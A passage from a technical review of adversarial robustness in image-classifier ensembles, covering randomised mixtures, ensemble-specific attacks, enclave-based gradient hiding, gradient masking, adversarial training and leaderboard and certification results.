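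Larger ensembles have a higher ceiling. If the members are sorted from most to least robust, and the attacker can fool the k-th on a share e_k of images, then for any odds

$$\text{attack success} \;\ge\; \min_k \frac{e_k}{k} .$$

If the attacker can always fool each of N members individually, robust accuracy is therefore at most 1 − 1/N, or 66.7% for three members and 80% for five. To reach this limit, the defender needs members so different that no change to an image fools two of them at once. The three DVERGE networks' robust accuracy was 14.9%, far below the limit.

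A random mixture is never less robust than its weakest member. If all members are equally robust, choosing among them at random cannot reduce robustness, whereas averaging their logits might. This suggests that a defender should start with members of similar robustness. Adding a second member that an attacker can fool more than twice as often as the first can never make the mixture more robust than the first member alone.

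Dbouk and Shanbhag built a training method, BARRE, on these results. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture, including itself. Against ARC on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, five small ResNet-20 networks had 47.4% robust accuracy, compared with 42.0% for one network. Accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 76.3% compared with 73.2%. Five networks with independent adversarial training reached 45.8% robust accuracy, so about 70% of the gain in robustness did not require BARRE.

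These gains are modest but more credible than BAT's, because they were measured with an attack designed for random ensembles. The defence also needs little extra computation in use, because only one network processes each image. A set of four ResNet-18 networks with BARRE kept 52.1% accuracy, about the same as four networks trained to answer together (52.2%), with a quarter of the computation.

### Mixing defences instead of plain models

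The members of a mixture can also be complete defences. Rathbun and colleagues' method, Game theoretic Mixed Experts (GaME), sets the probability of choosing each defence from a given list. Their list included adversarially trained networks, spiking networks, and two defences that change the image before classifying it.

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a series of image transformations in random order and with random settings. Trash is Treasure (TiT) uses two models. When an image arrives, the defence runs an attack on the first model and passes the altered image to the second, which has learnt to classify adversarial examples made against the first:

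$$y = C_a\big(\psi(x, C_b)\big),$$

where ψ is the attack, C_b the first model and C_a the second. The attacker therefore has to design an image that still fools C_a after the defence has altered it again.

Rathbun and colleagues attacked nine defences on CIFAR-10 and measured how often images made to fool one defence also fooled the others. The average transfer rate was 21.62%. Images made against BaRT with one transformation fooled an adversarially trained ViT only 0.8% of the time, while images made against that ViT fooled a TiT defence that also contains a ViT 78.3% of the time. The average is low partly because some attacks often failed against their own target, and images that fail there are unlikely to fool other defences. For example, the strongest attack on the adversarially trained ResNet fooled it on just 48% of images.

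### Averaging gradients over the defence's own randomness

A gradient computed for one random set of transformations may be useless for the next. Athalye and colleagues overcame this problem in 2018 when they attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had tested it with an attack that used a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues bypassed the defence by optimising over the whole distribution of patterns.

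Rathbun and colleagues combined this averaging with momentum in the Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation (MIME). At each step, it draws N random transformations t₁, …, t_N, just as the defence would, and updates a running gradient:

$$g^{(i)} = \gamma\, g^{(i-1)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L}{\partial t_j(x^{(i)})} .$$

γ sets how much of the previous gradient carries over. The formula uses the gradient with respect to the transformed image, so the attacker doesn't need the derivative of the transformation. BaRT with five transformations had at least 39.5% robust accuracy against each of MIM and Auto-PGD, but 15.5% against MIME.

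The Multi-Agent Gradient Expectation attack (MAGE) extends this to several defences. It follows a blended gradient with momentum, using MIME's average for randomised members, and sets the blend's weights automatically, as Auto-SAGA does.

A third attack, MAGE-D, is for ensembles that may reject an image when their members disagree. It first runs MAGE. If that fails, it runs targeted attacks to push the other members towards a wrong label that some member already gave. Against an undefended ResNet and BiT model on CIFAR-10, MAGE left 60.4% of images either correctly labelled or rejected, and MAGE-D left 10.4%. For a ViT and a BiT model on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figure fell from 85.3% to 0%. Rejecting images when members disagree therefore gives undefended models little protection against an attacker who aims for agreement.

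### Finding the best odds

With many defences and attacks, nobody can read the best odds off two crossing lines. GaME first runs every listed attack and records a table of payoffs, where r_{d,a} is the robust accuracy of defence d under attack a. It then finds the probabilities λ_d that give the best worst case r:

$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\; r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d \lambda_d\, r_{d,a} \ge r \;\text{ for every attack } a, \qquad \sum_d \lambda_d = 1, \quad \lambda_d \ge 0 .$$

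This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. The game between the ViT and the BiT model is the same calculation with two defences and three attacks.

For CIFAR-10, Rathbun and colleagues attacked seven defences, individually and in pairs. If only one defence classifies each image, the best mixture uses the adversarially trained ResNet 36.5% of the time, a converted spiking network 27.0%, BaRT with five transformations 23.6%, another spiking network 9.4%, and the adversarially trained ViT 3.5%. The converted spiking network has no robustness to direct attacks, but the mixture includes it because it often labels images correctly when the attack targets other defences.

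GaME can also draw a group of defences that answer together, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. In a further version, the group may reject an image. The table shows the worst robust accuracy under the listed attacks, with a budget of 0.031, and the accuracy on clean images:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust | Tiny ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
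| Best single defence | 45% | 82% | 11% | – |
| One at random, equal odds | 52% | 89% | 18% | 57% |
| One at random, best odds | 56% | 86% | 22% | 72% |
| Groups, best odds | 63% | 94% | 25% | 64% |
| Groups that may reject, best odds | 82% | 83% | 57% | 64% |

Rathbun and colleagues emphasise improvements of 37.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 45.65 on Tiny ImageNet, though their conclusion swaps the two figures. Both come from the version with rejection, which counts an altered image as a success for the defence if the group rejects it, whereas the single defences could not reject images. Without rejection, the gains are about 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Choosing one defence at random, using the best probabilities, gives a gain of about 11 points on each dataset.

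Clean accuracy also depends on the version. On CIFAR-10, groups without rejection were more accurate on clean images than the most robust single defence. Allowing rejection lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 83%. With rejection, robust accuracy stayed at 82.3% regardless of group size, probably because the list of attacks includes leaving the image unaltered, and a group that rejects clean images does badly on unaltered ones.

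Some of the published clean accuracies make the most robust mixtures look slightly better than they are. The text lists clean accuracies of 96.2% for CIFAR-10 and 72.6% for Tiny ImageNet alongside the best robust accuracies of 63% and 24.5%, but the detailed results show that the clean and robust figures come from different mixtures. The mixtures with those clean accuracies had robust accuracies of 61.2% and 23.1%.

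### Attacks that are not on the list

The equilibrium guarantees the defender a minimum expected robust accuracy against every attack in the table and any random choice among them, but not against other attacks. Rathbun and colleagues tested their mixtures on 200 images per attack that they had not used to set the odds. In one series of tests, the predicted and measured values differed by 1.73 points on average. This is good evidence that the odds work for new images, but the tests did not include new attacks.

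For a fixed set of defences, adding an attack cannot raise the value of the game. Adding SAGA to the game between the ViT and the BiT model lowered the value from 35.4% to 26.2%. A similar fall is likely here.

The listed joint attacks target only two defences at a time, although the CIFAR-10 mixture draws from five. Attacking pairs saves computation, and MAGE works poorly on larger groups. When Rathbun and colleagues used MAGE on three undefended models at once, averaging the models' probabilities still gave the right label on 54.6% of images. Direct attacks reduce each of these models' accuracy to almost zero, so much of that robustness is probably due to the weakness of the attack.

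The attacks on random defences could also be stronger. The payoffs for BaRT come from MIME with ten random draws per step. In a stronger setting, MIME lowered BaRT's robust accuracy from 15.5% to 8.2% with five transformations, and from 43.2% to 23.2% with ten.

A third weakness of GaME is that its game averages each attack's results over all images before the attacker chooses, as the game between the ViT and the BiT model did. A white-box attacker could instead run every listed attack on each image and submit the version that fools the members most likely to answer. This needs no new algorithm, and it can't do worse than the best single attack on the list.

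How far the 56% for one defence at a time could fall depends on how well future attacks fool all the members at once. If a single attack could hold every member to the lowest robust accuracy that any listed attack achieves against it, the mixture would keep only

$$0.365 \times 45 + 0.236 \times 17 + 0.035 \times 28.5 + 0.094 \times 1 + 0.270 \times 0 \;\approx\; 21.5\% .$$

That is less than half of what the adversarially trained ResNet keeps by itself. No known attack achieves this, and the defences may differ enough to prevent it. But more than a third of the time, the mixture uses one of two spiking networks that have almost no robustness, so its advantage over the ResNet depends on attackers being unable to fool these two and the other members at once.

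## Ensembles that hide or distort their gradients

A mixture chosen by testing against known attacks will look more robust than it is if something in it weakens those attacks. SAGA and most other white-box attacks rely on gradients, and a defence can interfere with gradients without changing which images it gets wrong. Pelta is designed to do this by keeping part of the calculation in secure hardware. The ensemble in "Ensemble everything everywhere" seems to have interfered with gradients unintentionally.

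### Pelta and the hidden first layers

In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. A server sends everyone the model, each participant improves it on local data and returns the changes, and the server merges them. Every participant therefore has white-box access to the model. A dishonest participant can use the local copy to make adversarial examples, then use them against the other participants' copies. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) gives the example of stickers that make other participants' cars misread road signs.

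Pelta uses an enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. Enclaves on ordinary mobile chips may hold only about 30 MB, while a large transformer can exceed 500 MB, so Pelta hides only the layers closest to the image. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top \delta ,$$

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of the hidden layers, and J describes how that output changes with each pixel value. Pelta hides J, along with the weights from which the attacker could calculate it. The attacker still sees δ and all the later layers, and can run the model on any picture.

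In a vision transformer (ViT), the hidden part cuts the picture into patches, multiplies each patch by a matrix and adds a vector for its position. In a BiT model, the hidden part is the first convolution and the operation after it. The hidden parts of a ViT and a BiT model together need less than 16 MB of enclave memory.

To test SAGA against the shield, Queyrut and colleagues replaced the missing Jᵀ with a transposed convolution, which spreads each entry of δ over a block of pixels. They filled it with random numbers. The ensemble was ViT-L-16 and a BiT model under random selection, and each test used 1,000 correctly classified images. The table gives robust accuracy:

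| Dataset | Shielded | ViT | BiT | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neither | 28.1% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT only | 99.2% | 0.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT only | 14.1% | 78.9% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neither | 5.2% | 18.3% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 99.8% | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | Neither | 6.3% | 15.2% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet | Both | 97.5% | 76.2% | 87.0% |

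Shielding one member makes the other easier to fool, because SAGA effectively attacks only the member whose gradient is intact. When both were shielded, the attack on CIFAR-10 did no better than random noise, which left the ensemble with 98.9% accuracy. But on ImageNet, it still fooled the BiT model on 23.8% of images, while random noise fooled it on none. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that the BiT model's first visible layer still shows which part of the picture matters.

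Auto-PGD was more effective against single models, even with the random replacement. It fooled the shielded BiT model on 42.7% of CIFAR-10 images and a shielded ResNet-56 on 42.9%, perhaps partly because it returns to the best image found so far. The attacker can measure the loss of each image without knowing J, so the attack works partly as a search. Queyrut and colleagues recommend hiding more layers of such networks.

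### Recovering what Pelta hides

Pelta's shield does not change the model's predictions, so every image that fooled the unshielded ensemble would also fool the shielded one. The shield can only make such images harder to find. How much harder depends on how well the attacker can replace Jᵀ, and random numbers are a very poor replacement.

For the transformer, the attacker could probably recover the hidden matrix exactly. The later layers run outside the enclave, so the enclave has to release the output of the last hidden layer for every picture. For patch p, that output is

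$$z_p = E\,x_p + b_p ,$$

where x_p holds the patch's pixel values, E is the hidden matrix and b_p the position vector. A black picture, with all pixel values zero, reveals b_p for every patch. If the attacker then sets one pixel value in a patch to 1 and subtracts b_p, the result is one column of E. A patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels has 768 values, so E has 768 columns. All 196 patches share the same E, so one picture can reveal 196 columns, and four pictures reveal them all. Including the black one, the attacker needs five pictures.

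Once the attacker has E, they can complete the chain rule, and SAGA works as it did without the shield. This conclusion is calculated from the published design and has not been tested as an attack, but it relies only on subtraction. Queyrut and colleagues argue that hiding two sets of learned numbers, E and the position vectors, prevents an exact recovery. But the attacker doesn't need a general way to separate them, because subtracting the output for the black picture cancels the position vectors. A convolution is also linear, so similar test pictures would reveal the BiT model's first filters. If the shield also covers an operation that discards information, such as taking the maximum over neighbouring values, the attacker would need more pictures or an approximation.

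Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that first layers taken from a public model would give an attacker a good guess at what is hidden, and they advise defenders to train their own. They also acknowledge that an attacker could train a replacement for the hidden layers, but they expect this to be difficult because the server keeps updating the model and training takes resources. That argument would be reasonable if Pelta hid much of the model, but it hides only 1.34% of ViT-L-16 and far less of the BiT models.

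Research on model copying, a different threat, also suggests that hiding only part of a model gives weak protection. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) used public pre-trained models to try to copy models that run partly in an enclave. One of the five designs they tested hid the first four layers. The copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made from fully hidden models, compared with 4.24 times when nothing was hidden. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models whose exposed parts are disguised. Its attack recovered the hidden structure and produced close copies. Such copies would give an attacker gradients for every layer.

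Hiding the whole model would remove these openings, but Zhang, Gong and colleagues estimate that it could take up to 50 times as long to run. The attacker would also still have black-box access, and Queyrut and colleagues say Pelta offers no protection against that. The transfer rates that Mahmood and colleagues measured imply that images made on a separate transformer would reduce the robust accuracy of this kind of CIFAR-10 pair to about 31%. Making those images requires no gradients from the defended models, so the estimate applies with or without the shield. The 98.8% figure therefore applies to an attacker who guesses the missing numbers at random, and we can infer little from it about a more capable one.

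### An ensemble made from one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) designed the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* to make a classifier depend less on fine detail, not to hide its gradients. They took inspiration from the small movements of the eye. Their network receives copies of each picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all enlarged to the same size and stacked together. The defence adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour.

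They also attached a simple classifier to each of the network's layers. An attack on the last layer hardly changed the predictions from most earlier layers, and an attack on an early layer left the later layers' predictions mostly unchanged. The layers of one network can therefore serve as an ensemble. As with separate models, though, low transfer between layers doesn't show that the ensemble can withstand an attack on all of its layers at once.

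The ensemble combines the members' scores by a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one very confident member from deciding the answer. Let z_{n,c} be the score that member n gives to category c. The rule takes three steps:

$$a_{n,c} = z_{n,c} - \max_j z_{n,j}, \qquad b_{n,c} = a_{n,c} - \max_m a_{m,c}, \qquad Y_c = \operatorname{median}_n\, b_{n,c} .$$

The first subtraction sets each member's highest score to zero. The second sets the highest score in each category to zero, to favour categories on which several members agree. The category with the highest Y wins. When the members are layers of one network, the rule uses the third-highest value instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate. Here is an invented example in which an attack has made one member extremely confident of the wrong answer:

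| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Member 3 (fooled) | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging returns "dog" and CrossMax returns "cat".

### What the first tests reported

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a 152-layer ResNet and tested it with a version of Croce and Hein's automatic attacks adapted to random defences. The budget was 8/255, or about 0.031. Their robust accuracies are compared here with the best defences then on a public leaderboard:

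| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One multi-resolution network | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| The same network as saved after its last three training rounds | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| One network with its layers combined | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three networks with their layers combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best earlier defence | 73.7% | 42.7% |

These results would have been remarkable, because the ensemble nearly matched the best defence on CIFAR-10 and beat it on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. But the CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 78.1% has a margin of error of about seven points, and its lead over 73.7% could be due to chance.

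Fort and Lakshminarayanan also believed in the defence because attacks on their model, when allowed to make large changes to a picture, changed it in ways that made sense to people, such as adding an edge that divided a pear into two apples. They proposed that models whose adversarial examples look meaningful also tend to be robust.

### How noise and CrossMax masked the gradients

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues showed that most of this robustness came from gradient masking. The loss changed so abruptly between nearby images that the gradient was a poor guide for attacks.

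They traced the masking to both the randomness and CrossMax. The noise changes the gradient at every run, as BaRT's random transformations do. CrossMax can add to the problem by holding a class's score constant. In the example above, two of the three members put "cat" first, so the final score for "cat" is exactly zero and stays there under any small change to the picture. An attack that tries to lower the score therefore has no direction to follow.

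The attack can still try to raise the score for "dog", but that score depends only on how far Member 2 ranks "dog" below "cat", so the gradient contains no information about Member 1. After a small step, a different member may supply the median, and the gradient may abruptly change direction. In an ensemble of 54 layers, each category's score likewise depends on only a few layers at a time.

Attackers have standard ways around both problems. They can average the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did. To get round CrossMax, they can make adversarial examples on a copy of the ensemble that averages the members' scores instead, then use them on the real ensemble. With such techniques, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

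The starting figures are lower than the headline results of 78% and 51%, which come from larger ensembles with adversarial training. Those ensembles use the same noise and the same rule, so their results are unreliable too, although adversarial training may have given them more real robustness than the versions without it.

### An error in the refutation

The corrected figures of 11% and 14% replace earlier ones that were close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the first version of the attack exceeded the perturbation limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the perturbation from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The largest change to a pixel value therefore grew from 8/255 in the first round to about 16/255 in the second and 24/255 in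 the third, and could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake.

Fort then ran an attack that stayed within the budget, against a stronger version of the defence than the public demonstration used in the refutation. The defence kept more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fort calls this preliminary result non-trivial robustness, which is fair for a network without adversarial training. But it is less than half of what the original study reported for such networks, and well below the 42.7% of the best earlier defence. The two sides disagree about how much robustness is left, but both sets of results show that the original figures were far too high.

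Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count against the defence. If an attack really changes what a picture shows, the model is right to change its answer. At a lecture, the audience saw two altered pictures and a short list of categories, and mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. But two tiny pictures and so few options cannot show how many of the successful attacks really changed what the picture showed.

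### Signs of masking in an ensemble

The clearest warning sign in the original results for "Ensemble everything everywhere" is that combining three saved versions of one network raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.4% to 68.0%. Versions from consecutive training rounds have nearly the same weights, so an image that fools one should usually fool the others. When an ensemble gains this much from near-copies, the combining rule has probably obstructed the attack.

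Another sign is an altered picture that fools the defence once but not again. The headline figures come from feeding the attacked pictures back to the defence. For the single multi-resolution network on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust accuracy of 41.4%, compared with only 21.9% at the end of the attack itself. Probably many pictures fooled the network under one draw of the noise but not the next. An evaluator who sees such a gap should average the gradient over more draws and check whether robust accuracy keeps falling.

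Randomness can weaken an attack less than this. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that ordinary PGD, without averaging over draws, was very effective against random ensembles of conventionally trained networks with the same architecture, because the same images fooled every member. The attack could fail against more diverse ensembles, so testers cannot assume that success against similar networks will carry over to a mixed ensemble. The paper also reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models, which means a model can mask its gradients even without an obviously troublesome component.

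Two of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list have also appeared in practice. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, MIM with an unlimited budget still left a small ResNet with 16% accuracy. The researchers changed the loss function instead of adding more attacks of the same type. Against the ResNet-56 shielded by Pelta, one-step FGSM was more effective than multi-step PGD, leaving 75.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 81.3% for PGD.

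For ensembles, the most useful test is often to replace the part that might be masking the gradient and attack the altered copy. The evaluator can swap an unusual combining rule for a plain average, or a hidden layer for a trained approximation, then test the images from this attack on the real defence. If these images fool the defence more often than images from a direct attack, the defence's own gradients are misleading. *MUTEN* (2021) applies a similar idea to single models by attacking a model together with several altered copies that need no extra training. Yu, Gao and Xu developed *MORA* specifically to evaluate ensembles. The attack changes the weight given to each member.

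Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the last step of CrossMax with a mean, and robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1% in one CIFAR-100 test. They took the lack of a complete collapse as evidence against gradient masking. But both versions contained the same random noise, which could mask the gradients of either one. They would have learned more by testing whether adversarial images made to fool the averaged version also fooled the original.

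Withstanding attacks that use no gradients does not prove that a defence is robust. *REGroup* (2020), an ensemble defence that combines rankings of the categories, withstood three such attacks better than an ordinary classifier did, and its designers concluded that it did not mask gradients. But such attacks may also fail because noise or an irregular boundary disrupted their search.

No single sign proves that a network is masking its gradients, or that it isn't, partly because masking comes in degrees. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore proposes metrics for how strongly a network masks its gradients. An evaluator also has to check the attack for errors that favour the attacker. Comparing each final image with the original, pixel by pixel, would have caught the mistake in the first refutation of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

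## Ensembles whose members are already robust

Most of the ensembles that attackers broke had members with almost no robustness of their own. Combining diverse models should help more when each member can already withstand some attacks, as the results for adversarially trained spiking pairs suggested.

### Training a network on attacks

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a single network robust. Ordinary training minimises the loss on unaltered pictures, while adversarial training minimises the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

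$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x', y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. In practice, the training program attacks the current network, usually with several steps of PGD, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's automatic set of four attacks, as its standard test. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), an ordinary network correctly labels 94.78% of clean pictures and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues correctly labels 87.14% of clean pictures and 44.04% of attacked ones.

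The attack used in training has to be strong. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined networks trained on one-step attacks, which take much less computation than multi-step attacks. Such a network can lower its training loss without becoming robust, by making the loss curve so sharply around each image that a single step fails to find a strong attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary ImageNet network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version.

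With a perturbation budget of about 0.063, the trained network also misclassified 26.6% of images under a direct one-step attack and 36.3% of images made to attack a different, undefended network. A higher error rate on transferred images is a warning sign of gradient masking.

### Borrowing attacks from other models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to stop a network from weakening the attacks used to train it. The training data also include pictures altered to fool several other networks, which are already trained and stay fixed. The new network cannot weaken these attacks because its weights play no part in making them. The defender uses the other networks only during training and deploys a single model, so classifying an image takes no extra computation.

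The method is meant to defend against black-box attackers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the network's error under a future black-box attack is bounded if the attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training. Their best network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which other entrants attacked it without access to the model. The condition on attack strength matters more now, because attacks such as OPS transfer far better than the usual attacks of that time.

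*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that white-box attackers can still get round the defence with a one-step attack preceded by a small random step. It also reports that the defence needs less computation per batch than standard adversarial training, but converges more slowly and gives slightly lower accuracy.

### Robust networks trained together

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, keep all the networks in use. Their method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), starts from an existing ensemble and trains it further:

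1. Attack the whole ensemble with PGD.
2. For each altered picture, rank the members by the probability they give to the correct label.
3. Assign the picture to one member at random, favouring those ranked higher. With eight members, the first gets it about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on.
4. Train each member on its share, with an extra penalty for very confident predictions on pictures that the ensemble gets wrong.

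Each member therefore specialises in difficult pictures that it already handles relatively well. In a test with ADP under PGD, assigning each picture to the weakest member instead lowered robust accuracy from 46.3% to 41.3%. The penalty is meant for wrong labels, but the printed formula takes the highest probability over all labels, so it can also penalise confident correct predictions.

The main tests averaged the outputs of eight small ResNet-20 networks. Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four earlier methods, including ADP and DVERGE. CLDL rewards diversity in both predictions and gradients, and SoE trains members to cover for one another. The table shows accuracy before and after iGAT, with AutoAttack at 8/255:

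| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.1% → 85.0% | 35.5% → 40.4% | 60.5% → 60.2% | 17.4% → 17.9% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% → 85.5% | 39.2% → 39.5% | 63.1% → 63.1% | 17.3% → 18.6% |
| CLDL | 84.2% → 85.1% | 37.0% → 37.1% | 58.1% → 59.6% | 15.5% → 14.4% |
| SoE | 82.2% → 81.1% | 32.7% → 34.5% | 62.6% → 63.2% | 15.9% → 16.2% |

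The starting ADP ensemble must have been adversarially trained, since plain ADP has no robustness even at 0.01. Only its CIFAR-10 result improved by more than two points. The advertised gain of up to 17% is a relative increase, from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD.

Deng and Mu do not report how well each member withstands a direct attack, so the ensemble's gain over its best member is unknown. They do compare the improved ADP ensemble with a separately trained ResNet-18 about five times its size. Under PGD, the ensemble had 46.3% robust accuracy and the ResNet-18 had 38.3%. But this ResNet-18 was a weak baseline. Another ResNet-18, listed on RobustBench, has 52.48% robust accuracy under the harder AutoAttack, 12 points more than iGAT's best result, with 85.71% clean accuracy and no extra training data.

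The networks tested with iGAT also do not seem to meet the main condition of the theorem behind it, though the theorem may still describe something real about ensembles. Deng and Mu consider pairs of similar pictures from different categories, which are hard for adversarially trained networks to separate. They prove that two networks combined make fewer errors on such pairs than one network does on average, if each is right with a sufficiently high score at least 42.5% of the time. To check this, they measured how often members correctly labelled images made to fool the ensemble. For ADP with iGAT the figure was 46.0%, but in 43.6% of those cases the winning score was below 0.5, which is too low to count, so only about 26% remain, short of the required 42.5%.

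### Pairing a robust classifier with an accurate one

A defender may instead accept the robustness of one good model and use a second to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do this without any further training. If h is the robust classifier's list of probabilities and g the accurate classifier's, the mixture is

$$f = (1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha\,h, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

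The accurate classifier has no robustness, and under attack it is often very confident of a wrong label. MixedNUTS therefore ignores its confidence and gives probability 1 to whichever label it prefers. In the worst case, this adds 1 − α to the score of a wrong label. The robust classifier still prevails if its correct label leads every other label by more than

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} .$$

On CIFAR-100, α is 0.986, so the accurate classifier can change the answer only where the robust classifier's probabilities for its top two labels differ by no more than about 1.4 percentage points.

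Combining a robust classifier with an accurate one works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose that on a clean picture of a cat, the robust classifier gives "dog" 30.5% and "cat" 30.0%. The accurate classifier's vote for "cat" is enough to correct the mistake. If an attack makes the accurate classifier vote for "dog", but the robust one still gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 25%, the answer remains "cat".

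MixedNUTS widens the difference between these two situations before mixing. It standardises the robust classifier's logits, pushes the low ones towards zero, and raises the rest to a power, which makes confident predictions more confident and uncertain ones more uncertain. The transformation has only three parameters, which are chosen together with α by a search on 1,000 attacked images.

| | Robust member: clean, attacked | MixedNUTS: clean, attacked | Accurate member: clean, attacked |
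|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27%, 71.07% | 95.19%, 69.71% | 98.50%, 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22%, 42.67% | 83.08%, 41.80% | 91.38%, 0% |
| ImageNet | 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% | 86.18%, 0% |

The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. On all three datasets, the mixture is about one point less robust than its robust member, but its clean accuracy is 1.9 to 7.9 points higher. On CIFAR-100, the gain in accuracy easily outweighs the loss in robustness.

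These figures are credible because Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to their own defence. Giving the accurate classifier's label probability 1 removes that classifier's gradient, and the transformation can flatten the robust classifier's gradient. They therefore computed gradients on a smooth version of the mixture and tested the resulting images on the real mixture. When they attacked through the full transformation instead, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97% rather than 41.80%. A black-box attack then succeeded on 12 images where the gradient attacks had failed, compared with none when they used the smooth version.

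### Where ensembles stand on RobustBench

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench had 99 entries, the newest from 2024. The top five were all single models. Three entries used ensembles:

| Rank | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixture by Bai's group | 95.23% | 68.06% |
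| 71 | Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s | 86.04% | 51.56% |

The two mixtures have the highest clean accuracies on the list, higher than even the undefended network's. MixedNUTS ranks third on CIFAR-100 and fourth on ImageNet in the collection of downloadable models. It would probably rank higher on CIFAR-10 if its robust member were the current leader, but results so far suggest it would still be slightly less robust than that leader.

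*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only defences that have usable gradients and give the same answer every time, because other defences often just make gradient attacks harder. Its leaderboard therefore excludes ensembles that select a member at random, such as Dbouk and Shanbhag's BARRE. Their absence is not evidence against them.

### Proofs instead of attacks

Robust accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular image within a given budget alters the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with such a proof.

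RobustBench lists one model with certificates for the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, scales to much larger networks. The defence adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Each pixel value gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

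$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so it gives the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a probability. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins on 80% of noisy copies is certified to a radius of 0.42, and one that wins on 99% to 1.16.

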